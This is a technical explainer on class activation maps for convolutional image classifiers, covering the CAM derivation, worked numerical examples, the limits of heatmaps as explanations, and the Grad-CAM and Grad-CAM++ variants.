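# Class activation maps: how they locate the evidence behind an image classification, and how they are built into interpretable models

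## How an image classifier reaches a decision, and what a heatmap is meant to explain

A class activation map is a coarse grid of numbers for one image and one class. Each number estimates how much the matching region of the image contributes to an image classifier's score for that class. Software usually enlarges the grid and lays it over the image in colour to make a heatmap, such as a photograph of a dog with a warm-coloured patch over the head. The original method, from 2015, worked only with certain networks. Many variants have followed, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose, refine or evaluate them. People use the maps to check what a classifier relies on, for instance in medical imaging, where a correct diagnosis based on the wrong part of an X-ray can hide a serious fault.

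How far a map can support that use depends on how the classifier computes its score.

### From pixels to probabilities

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a standard example of a convolutional network. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs one probability for each of 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

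The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small block of learned weights. In the first layer of ResNet-50, each filter covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 147 weights. The network places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. It then moves the filter two pixels along, a step known as the stride, and repeats. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge at a certain angle. The sums, arranged by position, form a feature map, also known as a channel. Each filter produces one feature map, so the first layer's 64 filters produce 64 maps, each 112 by 112 because of the two-pixel stride.

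Later layers apply the same operation to feature maps instead of pixels. Their filters span all the incoming channels, so they can respond to combinations of earlier patterns. Between layers, the network replaces negative values with zero. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single one. ResNet-50 also has shortcut connections. Each block of three layers computes a correction, which the network adds to the block's input. Kaiming He and colleagues found that this made very deep networks much easier to train. The grids shrink through the network as the number of channels grows, from 56 by 56 with 256 channels to 28 by 28 with 512, then 14 by 14 with 1,024, and finally 7 by 7 with 2,048.

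Global average pooling then replaces each of the 2,048 feature maps with its mean over the 49 positions. The linear head, the last layer with weights, computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, by taking a weighted sum of those 2,048 means and adding a constant. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. For example, with three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

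Pooling discards position. Shuffling the 49 grid positions before the averaging step, while keeping the 2,048 values at each position together, would leave every logit unchanged. The 7 by 7 grid is therefore the last stage at which the network has spatial information, so methods for class activation maps usually take their values from it. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three scores in the example doesn't change the probabilities, and a class can gain probability because another class's logit fell.

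### From a grid position back to the image

Each grid position corresponds only loosely to one 32-by-32-pixel tile of the image, the size you get by dividing 224 pixels by 7. Heatmaps make the match look closer than it is because the software stretches each value over about that area.

The receptive field of a grid position is the part of the input image that can influence its value. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a rule for finding its width by working backwards from the last layer. In a layer with filter width k and stride s, r adjacent output positions depend on s·r + (k − s) input positions. One position after a 3-wide filter with stride 1 therefore depends on three positions before it. Adding another such layer before that one makes it five, and adding a 3-wide filter with stride 2 before both makes it eleven. For ResNet-50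 the rule gives 483 pixels, so the field reaches 241 pixels to either side of its centre. This is more than the width of the image, so each of the 49 positions can in principle respond to every pixel.

In practice, pixels near the centre of the receptive field influence the output most. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence as the derivative of one output value with respect to each input pixel, and attributed the pattern to the number of paths from each pixel to the output. In a one-dimensional network with ten layers of equally weighted filters, each two positions wide, a pixel at the edge of the field reaches the output along one path, while the middle pixel has 252. As layers are added, these counts approach a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers,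 while the width of the field grows in proportion to the number of layers. The proof needs simplifying assumptions, but trained networks behaved similarly. In a residual network with 16 blocks that labelled street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but the region with a noticeable influence was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after it.

That network differs from ResNet-50 in its task and in the resolution of its last grid, so the figure is only a guide. It suggests that the heatmap value over a 32-pixel tile summarises a blurred region several times wider, centred somewhere near the tile. This is probably precise enough to tell one side of a picture from the other, but not to trace an outline.

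A designer could shrink the receptive field to tighten the link, but this might reduce accuracy. Across the networks that Araujo and colleagues compared, accuracy on ImageNet rose roughly with the logarithm of field size. But the networks also differed in depth, width and many other respects, and the researchers only conjecture that a large field is necessary for high accuracy.

### What the map answers and what it leaves open

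A CAM-family method is any method that explains a class score by a weighted combination of feature maps. It produces one number per grid position for the chosen class, and these numbers are meant to show where the evidence for that class lies. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the location of the evidence from the location of the object. If a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a correct map for "car" has to cover some road.

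The map does not show which feature of a region mattered. If the warm patch covers a husky's head, the network may have responded to the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or a sharp edge against snow. Different channels may have carried these patterns, but the map combines 2,048 channels into one weighted sum at each position, so it cannot show which pattern the network used. It also does not show how earlier layers built up that pattern.

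Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a Siberian husky. One map shows the evidence that the animal is a husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Anyone shown only the husky map would find it convincing. Rudin objects to the common practice of demonstrating a method on the correct class alone, because maps that barely change from class to class cannot explain why the model chose one class over another. Comparing maps for several classes is an easy way to check for this problem. Even when the maps differ, a map for one logit explains only that logit, and the final probability also depends on the logits of the other classes.

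### Post-hoc explanation and inherently interpretable models

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a finished model that was not designed to provide one. An inherently interpretable model is designed to compute its prediction from the same quantities that are shown as its explanation. The simplest example is a short weighted sum of meaningful features, because anyone can read off how the output would change if one feature changed.

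Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine and criminal justice, call for inherently interpretable models. She reasons that an explanation matching everything the original model computes would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the original. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. Even an explanation that agreed with the model on every output could misdescribe how the model produced them. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses. A second model that used race could imitate those predictions fairly well and wrongly attribute them to race, which the original model never used.

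This argument applies most directly to explanations of that type, where a separate, simpler model imitates a complex one. A class activation map has a narrower scope, and can describe the last step of the computation accurately without describing the fifty or so layers before it. Mucsányi and colleagues place such methods in the middle of a trade-off between soundness, meaning that an explanation reports the true causes of a prediction, and ease of understanding. The complete network is a perfectly sound explanation of itself but nobody can follow it, while a sparse linear approximation of the whole network is easy to follow but cannot be sound for all inputs. Rudin's complaint about incompleteness, illustrated by the husky and the flute, therefore seems more damaging to heatmaps than this argument.

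Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable, though critics usually reply that interpretable models do give up accuracy, or work only for the problems they were designed for. She has good evidence for tables of meaningful features. On data about electrical failures in New York, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and understanding the results helped the team repair the data, which improved performance by more than that. In Florida court records, a model of three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score with more than 130 inputs. Rudin expects such cases because, when many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple.

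Rudin's case is harder to make for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in vision and that interpretability has no clear definition there. Her main example is a network that compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to reach its prediction. She reports accuracy close to that of the ordinary networks it was based on, but admits that it is harder to train. This shows that the loss of accuracy can be small on some tasks, but not that it is small in general, so it has to be measured for each task. Post-hoc methods also have the practical advantage that they can be applied to existing networks. Rudin's policy proposal allows for this uncertainty, since it would rule out a black box in certain high-stakes settings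 only if an interpretable model performs equally well.

### Faithfulness and localisation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used, while localisation is the degree to which a map agrees with object boxes, masks or expert annotations. The two are easy to confuse because a map that closely matches the object looks correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, makes a similar distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

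A classifier can predict pneumonia from signs of which hospital took a chest X-ray, rather than from signs of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied radiographs from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. On the pooled images, a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone placed a random pneumonia case above a random case without it 86 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from these two sources. Its 7 by 7 activation maps highlighted, among other areas, a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left or right.

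That map makes sense for a network that identifies hospitals, although it looks absurd to a radiologist because nothing in the corner concerns the lungs. The map does not prove that the pneumonia network also relied on the token. However, the pneumonia network's accuracy fell at the third hospital system, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise where an image came from.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested whether regions highlighted by heatmaps affected a disease classifier's predictions. They trained networks on a collection in which every COVID-19 image came from one source and every negative image from another, as several published systems had done. Heatmaps frequently highlighted the left-right markers, whose style differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive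 and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative source lowered them. Swapping markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. The heatmaps had therefore correctly shown that the markers influenced the prediction, even though the markers were not signs of disease.

If an expert had outlined the lungs as the correct region, those maps would have received a poor localisation score. But the fault lay in the classifier, and a map confined to the lungs would have scored better while concealing it. Rudin herself says of the X-ray work by Zech and colleagues that even a post-hoc explanation would have kept such a problem from going unnoticed. A low localisation score can therefore arise because the map represents the model inaccurately or because the model relies on the wrong evidence.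 The score alone is not enough to determine which, so researchers have to intervene on the image or the network, as in the marker swap.

A map that looks reassuring should also be read with caution. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used CAM-family method, consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas, often the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. A finer-grained map computed from pixel-level gradients highlighted the same areas, but also monitor wiring, tubing and annotations on the film.

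## The original class activation map

### Average pooling and max pooling before 2015

Class activation maps depend on a network that ends by averaging each of its last feature maps, a design that slightly predates the method. Earlier convolutional networks such as AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, flattened the last feature maps into one list of numbers and passed it through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) objected that such layers tend to fit the training images too closely and hide how the class scores relate to the feature maps. Their network produced one final feature map per class, averaged each map, and fed the averages directly into softmax.

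Averaging was meant mainly to reduce overfitting, since it has no weights to learn. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network misclassified 10.41 per cent of the test images, compared with 11.59 per cent when a fully connected layer replaced the averaging. Lin and colleagues also interpreted the maps, which they called "categories confidence maps". In the examples they printed, the strongest values in the correct class's map lay roughly over the object, although the network had learned from class labels alone, but they did not measure how often this happened.

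Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, measured how well a network that used max pooling located objects. This network also computed a score map for each class, but took the highest value in the map as the class score. Each training image came with a list of the objects in it but not their locations. Training raised the highest score in the motorbike map if the list included a motorbike, and lowered it otherwise. Other positions in the map received no correction.

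At test time, the researchers counted a location as correct if the peak fell inside a box around an object of the right class, with a tolerance of 18 pixels. On the 20 classes of Pascal VOC 2012, the network reached a mean average precision of 74.5 per cent, a score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. Always guessing the centre of the image gave 50.9 per cent, and R-CNN, a detector trained on boxes, gave 74.8 per cent. The network was much worse at finding an object's extent. When the researchers derived boxes from the scores and required them to overlap the true ones by half, precision was only 11.7 per cent. They attributed this partly to the network's focus on distinctive parts, such as the propeller of an aeroplane.

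### Deriving the map

In most networks, the classes share feature maps instead of each having its own. ResNet-50, for instance, uses the 2,048 channels of its last convolutional layer for all 1,000 classes. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed how to obtain a map for each class from shared channels, provided that the network ends in global average pooling and a linear head.

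Take one image and one class. Let fₖ(p) be the value of channel k at grid position p, N the number of positions, and wₖ the linear head's weight from channel k to the class. Pooling replaces each channel with its mean:

Fₖ = (1/N) Σₚ fₖ(p)

The linear head multiplies the means by the weights and adds a constant b, which gives the logit S:

S = b + Σₖ wₖ Fₖ

Substituting the first line into the second gives

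S = b + Σₖ wₖ (1/N) Σₚ fₖ(p)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the sum over channels can come first:

S = b + (1/N) Σₚ [ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p) ]

The expression in brackets has one value for each position. This is the class activation map, or CAM:

M(p) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

The logit is therefore the mean of the map plus the constant:

S = b + (1/N) Σₚ M(p)

Zhou and colleagues pool with a sum instead of a mean, and set b to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. Their logit is therefore the sum of the map's values. The sum and the mean differ only by the factor N, which the weights can absorb.

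The derivation is exact. Each grid position p adds M(p)/N to the logit, and these shares sum to the logit minus b, so the map satisfies completeness apart from that term. It therefore makes sense to call the values contributions, but they are contributions of grid positions to the logit, not of pixels to the probability.

The same algebra allows the network to apply the linear head's weights at every position and then average the results, instead of averaging the channels first. Applying the same weights separately at each position is a convolution with a filter one position wide. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, proved that with equal weights the two arrangements produce the same logits and the same maps. If the two networks are trained separately, their maps differ slightly because of randomness in training.

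Mucsányi and colleagues explain that for ResNet-50, the swap turns the 2,048 channels into 1,000 class maps of 7 by 7 values. The network then stores 49,000 numbers instead of 2,048 means, a negligible increase in memory for a network of that size. The map for any class is available as soon as the network has made its prediction. SoftCAM, a later design, makes this arrangement the classifier's last layer.

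After the swap, the network looks very much like Network in Network, with one map per class and an average at the end. One difference is that Network in Network set negative values to zero in its last layer, so its maps could hold only evidence in favour of a class, whereas a CAM can also have negative values.

The swap works only because pooling and the head are both linear. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers with non-linear steps between them, so no single weight connects a channel to a class. Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of such networks. Grad-CAM later avoided this by using gradients as weights.

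### A worked example, and what the picture leaves out

Suppose the last grid is two by two and has two channels. Channel 1 has 4 and 0 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row. Channel 2 has zeros in the top row and 2 and 2 in the bottom row. Both channels have a mean of 1. Class A has a weight of 1 for channel 1 and −0.5 for channel 2, class B has weights of 0 and 1, and neither class has an added constant.

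The logit for A is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the logit for B is 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.38 and 0.62, so the network chooses B. The map for A is 4, 0 / −1, −1. Its values add up to 2, so their mean is 0.5, which equals the logit for A, as the derivation requires. The map for B is 0, 0 / 2, 2, and its mean of 1 equals the logit for B. Channel 2 therefore raises the logit for B and lowers the logit for A.

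Heatmaps rarely show these numbers directly. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) describes two common ways to rescale a map to between 0 and 1. One sets negative values to zero and divides by the largest value. The other, min-max scaling, subtracts the smallest value and divides by the difference between the largest and smallest.

| Step | Class A | Class B |
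|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 4, 0 / −1, −1 | 0, 0 / 2, 2 |
| Negatives set to zero | 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 2, 2 |
| Then divided by the maximum | 1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 1, 1 |
| Min-max scaling of the raw map | 1, 0.2 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 1, 1 |

Clipping hides why A lost. The bottom row lowered A's total from 4 to 2, but in the clipped map it looks as neutral as the top right corner. The two clipped maps also have the same mean, so a reader can't tell which class the network preferred, even from the numbers.

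Dividing each map by its own maximum then removes information about how strong the evidence is. A's peak of 4 and B's peak of 2 both become 1. If a third class had weights of 0.01 and −0.005, its raw map would be a hundred times fainter than A's and its logit would be 0.005, but its heatmap would be identical to A's. A bright patch therefore shows only that the region scored highest within its own map. *CAPE* (2024) points out that dividing every class's map by one shared maximum would make the classes comparable again, but the values would still be relative, not amounts of the model's output.

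Min-max scaling keeps the order of the negative values but moves the zero point. In A's map, the top right corner, which contributed nothing, now has a value of 0.2, and the bottom row, which counted against the class, has a value of 0. Both scalings are sensitive to outliers. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that one extreme value can squeeze the others into such a narrow range that they look equally important.

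Finally, enlarging the grid usually blends neighbouring values. In this example, the single 1 in A's map would become a smooth spot that fades towards the middle of the picture. The network never computed the values in between, and a different blending method would change the spot's shape. A more informative display would use different colours for positive and negative values, keep one scale for all the classes and print the logits beside the maps. This would take almost no extra effort, but the pictures would be harder to read at a glance.

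### The 2015 experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested their maps by using them to find objects. They adapted AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet by removing the final layers, including some convolutional ones, to leave a finer grid, which gave better locations. AlexNet then ended in a grid of 13 by 13 positions, and the other two in grids of 14 by 14. They added a 1,024-channel convolutional layer, global average pooling and a linear head to each network, then trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet images.

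The maps therefore explain the altered networks, which were less accurate than the originals. The top-1 error is the share of validation images for which the network's first choice was wrong. It rose from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent for GoogLeNet and from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent for VGGnet. AlexNet's error rose most, from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, though adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9 per cent. The paper describes the loss as 1 to 2 per cent in most cases, which fits the top-5 error, where an image counts as wrong only if none of the network's five best guesses is right.

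These losses have different causes. AlexNet and VGGnet had to give up their fully connected layers, which in VGGnet held most of the weights. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues report in the conference version (2016) that this cut VGGnet's weights by 90 per cent. The original GoogLeNet already used average pooling, so the researchers could compute maps for it without any changes. They removed layers only to enlarge the grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, which lowered the top-5 localisation error on the validation images from 49.3 to 43.0 per cent. ResNet-50 also needs no changes, and so loses no accuracy, as long as the user accepts a coarse grid.

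To turn a map into a box, the researchers kept the positions with values above 20 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. An answer counted as correct if the class was right and the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total area they covered together. The top-5 localisation error is the share of images for which none of five such answers was correct.

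| Method, on the ImageNet test images | Trained on boxes? | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| CAM on the altered GoogLeNet | No | 42.9% |
| The same, with hand-chosen rules for boxes | No | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

The abstract compares 37.1 per cent with AlexNet's 34.2 per cent and calls the results remarkably close. However, the 37.1 per cent depends on how the researchers chose which boxes to submit. Instead of one box for each of the five most likely classes, they submitted a tight and a loose box for each of the first two classes and one loose box for the third, because this helped on the validation images. Without this scheme, the gap to AlexNet was 8.7 points instead of 2.9. Even with it, the gap to a GoogLeNet trained on boxes, which is the fairer comparison, was more than 10 points, and the researchers acknowledge that there was a long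 way to go. Still, it is striking that the method came this close without any boxes in training.

Newer networks have improved the figures only moderately. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) reports that the original method on ResNet-50 named the right class and drew an acceptable box for 47.7 per cent of ImageNet images. When the method was given the correct class, it drew an acceptable box for 60.8 per cent.

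Zhou and colleagues also compared average pooling with max pooling. They argued that the average rises when the network responds to every distinctive part of an object, while the maximum depends only on the best part, so the network has no reason to find the rest. GoogLeNet had a top-5 localisation error of 43.0 per cent on the validation images with average pooling and 45.3 per cent with max pooling. This small difference fits their argument, but the network with max pooling also had a top-5 classification error 0.7 points higher, which could account for some of it.

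The argument also has a gap, because average pooling rewards one very strong response as much as four weak ones. A map with the values 4, 0 / 0, 0 has the same mean as one with 1, 1 / 1, 1. Zhang and colleagues observed that CAMs often cover only a small part of the object, since a network can recognise a cat by its head alone. Partial coverage is a fault when drawing boxes, but not necessarily in an explanation, so these error rates are weak evidence about faithfulness.

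Two other results from Zhou and colleagues bear more directly on what the classifier relied on. In a hand-picked example, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part, so the maps changed with the class, unlike those for Rudin's husky and flute. The other result comes from photographs of 200 bird species. A classifier using the altered GoogLeNet's features identified 63.0 per cent of the birds from the full images. When the researchers cropped the images to boxes derived from the maps and trained the classifier again, accuracy rose to 67.8 per cent, close to the 70.5 per cent they got with hand-drawn boxes. The highlighted regions evidently contained most of the useful information, but because the researchers retrained the classifier, this result does not show what the first one had used.

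### Why a single map is ambiguous

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which makes the values in a CAM less reliable. Kim and colleagues show this by adding a constant to every position in every class's map. If the constant is 2, all the logits rise by 2 and every probability stays the same. In the worked example, A's map becomes 6, 2 / 1, 1, so the bottom row, which counted against A, now seems to count for it. Kim and colleagues say this violates the basic requirement that two classifiers which always give the same output should receive the same explanation. They note that min-max scaling cancels a constant shift because it subtracts the smallest value.

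It does not cancel the general version, in which the added map varies from place to place. Oh and Noh describe how this can arise in the linear head. Suppose we add 3 to the weight of channel 2 for both classes. A's weights become 1 and 2.5, and B's become 0 and 4. The new maps are 4, 0 / 5, 5 for A and 0, 0 / 8, 8 for B, with logits of 3.5 and 4. The logits still differ by 0.5, so the probabilities are still 0.38 and 0.62. Probabilities for every other image are also unchanged, because the change always adds the same amount to both logits. But the peak of A's map has moved from the top left corner to the bottom row, and rescaling cannot move it back.

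*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) generalises this beyond the linear head. It shows that adding any function of the image to all the logits leaves the training loss unchanged, and concludes that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), a slight modification to VGG19, a larger relative of VGG-16, changed the heatmaps computed from the logits but left the network's final outputs the same. Someone could use the same trick to make a classifier look as if it relied on respectable evidence.

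Without such tampering, the linear head of an ordinary network is unlikely to have a large shift. In each training step, the corrections to a channel's weights sum to zero across the classes, because the predicted probabilities and the correct answer both sum to one. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average weight at its random starting value, which is usually close to zero with 1,000 classes. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it further. The part common to all the classes' maps is therefore probably small in practice, but it comes from the training procedure, and the classifier's predictions don't depend on it.

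Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the ambiguity, because anything added to both classes cancels. In the example, B's map minus A's map is −4, 0 / 3, 3 both before and after the weights change. Its mean is 0.5, which is the difference between the logits and also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities (0.62 divided by 0.38 is about 1.65, or e to the power of 0.5). If the linear head has non-zero constants, their difference has to be added to the mean. A difference map thus has completeness for a quantity that the probabilities do determine, and it shows which positions favoured B over A and by how much.

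Kim and colleagues used difference maps to compare pairs of bird species that differ in only one to three body parts, such as the head or the wing. The maps should highlight those parts. CAM scored 29.6 per cent on average precision, while the four methods based on pixel gradients scored between 13.9 and 21.4 per cent. They rescaled each map to between 0 and 1 before subtracting, so contributions common to both maps would not have cancelled exactly. Subtracting the raw maps avoids this. Their own model, CALM, replaces logits with probabilities for each location.

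For users who want one map per class, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) offers a fix, developed for a different attribution method. It subtracts from each weight the average weight of that channel over all classes, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. In the example, A then has the map 2, 0 / −1.5, −1.5 both before and after the shift. This map compares A with the average of all classes. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, most of that average comes from classes that were never plausible for the image, so a comparison with the runner-up is usually more informative.

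Oh and Noh instead train a second linear head, in which each class has its own yes-or-no output, so a shift common to all classes would change the predictions. They compute the map from the positive weights of this head, but still classify with the original one. On ResNet-50, this raised the localisation score of the original CAM from 47.7 to 49.4 per cent, while on VGG-16 it made practically no difference. On photographs of birds and cars, it mostly gave larger improvements in a test that multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much the class score falls. These results do not isolate the effect of the ambiguity, because the new head is also trained differently and the method discards negative weights. The map also describes a head that did not make the prediction, which is a drawback if the purpose is explanation. A difference map avoids this because it is computed from the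 original head and needs no second one.

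## Other ways to weight the feature maps: gradients, masking and ablation

A CAM needs a network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer. VGG-16 doesn't fit this design, and neither do networks that caption images or answer questions about them, so later methods had to find the channel weights in another way. Eshghi and colleagues give the form that most of them share, which in the notation used for CAM is

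L(p) = h( Σₖ αₖ fₖ(p) )

As before, fₖ(p) is the activation of channel k at grid position p. αₖ is the channel's weight for the chosen class, and h usually clips negative totals to zero. CAM takes αₖ from the linear head. Other methods derive it from gradients, from the effect of masking the image or removing a channel, or from the activations alone.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients to weight the feature maps. The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit would change if the activation changed slightly. Backpropagation computes these gradients for all positions and channels in one backward pass.

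To explain a class with logit S, Grad-CAM runs the network on the image and computes the gradients at a chosen convolutional layer:

gₖ(p) = ∂S/∂fₖ(p)

It then averages each channel's gradients over the N positions to get one weight per channel:

αₖ = (1/N) Σₚ gₖ(p)

Finally, it forms the weighted sum of the feature maps and clips it:

L(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ fₖ(p))

The backward pass can stop at the chosen layer, so a map needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The network needs no changes or retraining, and S can be any output that has gradients, such as the score of a word in a caption. Users normally choose the last convolutional layer. In the examples from VGG-16 and AlexNet, maps became progressively worse at locating the object as they were taken from earlier layers.

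On CAM's own architecture, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM apart from a constant factor. The logit there is

S = b + Σₖ wₖ (1/N) Σₚ fₖ(p)

Raising one activation by a small amount raises the channel's mean by 1/N of that amount, and the linear head multiplies the change by wₖ. At every position, therefore,

gₖ(p) = wₖ/N

The average of N equal numbers is that same number, so αₖ = wₖ/N and

Σₖ αₖ fₖ(p) = M(p)/N

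where M is the CAM. In the earlier two-by-two example, class A had weights of 1 and −0.5. Grad-CAM's weights are 0.25 and −0.125, and its map before clipping is 1, 0 / −0.25, −0.25, a quarter of the CAM. The factor disappears when software rescales the map, so the heatmaps are identical if both methods clip negative values. Grad-CAM also inherits CAM's ambiguity, since a shift common to all the logits changes the gradients but not the probabilities.

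This equivalence can be used to check published comparisons. ResNet-50 has the architecture that CAM requires, so CAM and Grad-CAM should score the same on it. *CAPE* reports different scores. The regions that CAM highlighted for the two most likely classes overlapped by 84.4 per cent on ImageNet and by 0.1 per cent on images of blood cells, while Grad-CAM's overlapped by 100 per cent on both. The formulas cannot explain this difference, so it must come from the software or the settings. One possible cause is code that computed the map for the same class twice.

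Grad-CAM's advantage over CAM is that it works on networks such as VGG-16 without altering them. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a top-1 classification error of 30.4 per cent for the unaltered VGG-16 and 33.4 per cent for the version that CAM requires. When they drew boxes from the maps, the top-1 localisation error was 56.5 per cent for Grad-CAM and 57.2 per cent for CAM. This measure also requires the predicted class to be correct, which favours the more accurate classifier. Among correctly classified images, these figures imply that Grad-CAM drew an acceptable box for about 62 per cent and CAM for about 64 per cent. Grad-CAM therefore preserved the network's accuracy but did not locate objects better.

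In a separate test with one crop per image, leaving out the clipping raised the localisation error from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that negative values often mark objects of other classes. Replacing each gradient with its absolute value lowered the error slightly, to 58.2 per cent. That change counts evidence against a class as evidence for it, so a map can produce more accurate boxes even when it misrepresents the model.

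The researchers also used Grad-CAM to examine a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. In their examples, it relied on faces and hairstyles because it had learned a stereotype from search-engine images. After they balanced the training images and retrained the classifier, the maps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes instead, and the classifier did well on a balanced test set. The maps came from a few selected photographs, but they led to a change that the researchers could test.

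### Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM

Averaging the gradients can favour patterns that cover a large area. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a grid of 80 positions and three channels that detect different parts of an object, covering 15, 4 and 2 positions. Activations and gradients are both 1 where a channel detects its part and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all 80 positions, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest part almost disappears from the map. The same can happen when an image contains several objects of one class that activate different channels. The problem does not arise on CAM's own architecture, because a channel's gradient is the same at every position, whether or not the channel is active there.

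Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients and replaces the average with a weighted sum:

αₖ = Σₚ aₖ(p) max(0, gₖ(p))

In the example, the ideal coefficients aₖ(p) would give all three channels a weight of 1. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive a general formula for the coefficients from second and third derivatives. In the version that most software uses, it simplifies to

aₖ(p) = 1 / (2 + gₖ(p) Σ_q fₖ(q))

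where q runs over all positions in the channel.

The researchers tested Grad-CAM++ by multiplying each image by its heatmap before running VGG-16 on it. On ImageNet, confidence in the predicted class fell by an average of 36.8 per cent with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6 per cent with Grad-CAM. A map that leaves more of the image visible has an advantage in this test. Grad-CAM++ also matched object boxes better on photographs from Pascal VOC. With all values above a quarter of the maximum set to full brightness, its average overlap was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for Grad-CAM.

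Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, argue that the coefficients contribute almost nothing to this improvement. They point out that the derivation uses one equation per class to find thousands of unknown coefficients, so infinitely many solutions exist. It also treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. In VGG-16, the second term in the denominator is usually small compared with 2, so nearly all the coefficients are about one half. On one image, they ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, excluding outliers.

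With coefficients of one half, the three channels in the example would have weights of 7.5, 2 and 1, in the same proportion as Grad-CAM's, so the formula usually leaves the original problem unsolved. Lerma and Lucas also found a few very large coefficients, the largest around a million in magnitude, where the denominator came close to zero. These matter less if activations cannot be negative, because the denominator then approaches zero only where the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ discards those gradients.

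Lerma and Lucas looked for the source of the improvement by comparing Grad-CAM++ with a version of Grad-CAM that averages the positive gradients. They multiplied each of 4,219 images by its heatmap from each method and measured VGG-16's probability for the correct class. With gradients of the logits, this probability was 24 per cent higher for Grad-CAM++ than for Grad-CAM, and 16 per cent higher for the positive-gradient version. With gradients of the probabilities, the improvements were 27 and 25 per cent. Most of the benefit came from discarding negative gradients. Lerma and Lucas also found that some software computes the positive-gradient version but labels it Grad-CAM, so two programs can produce different "Grad-CAM" maps for the same image and network.

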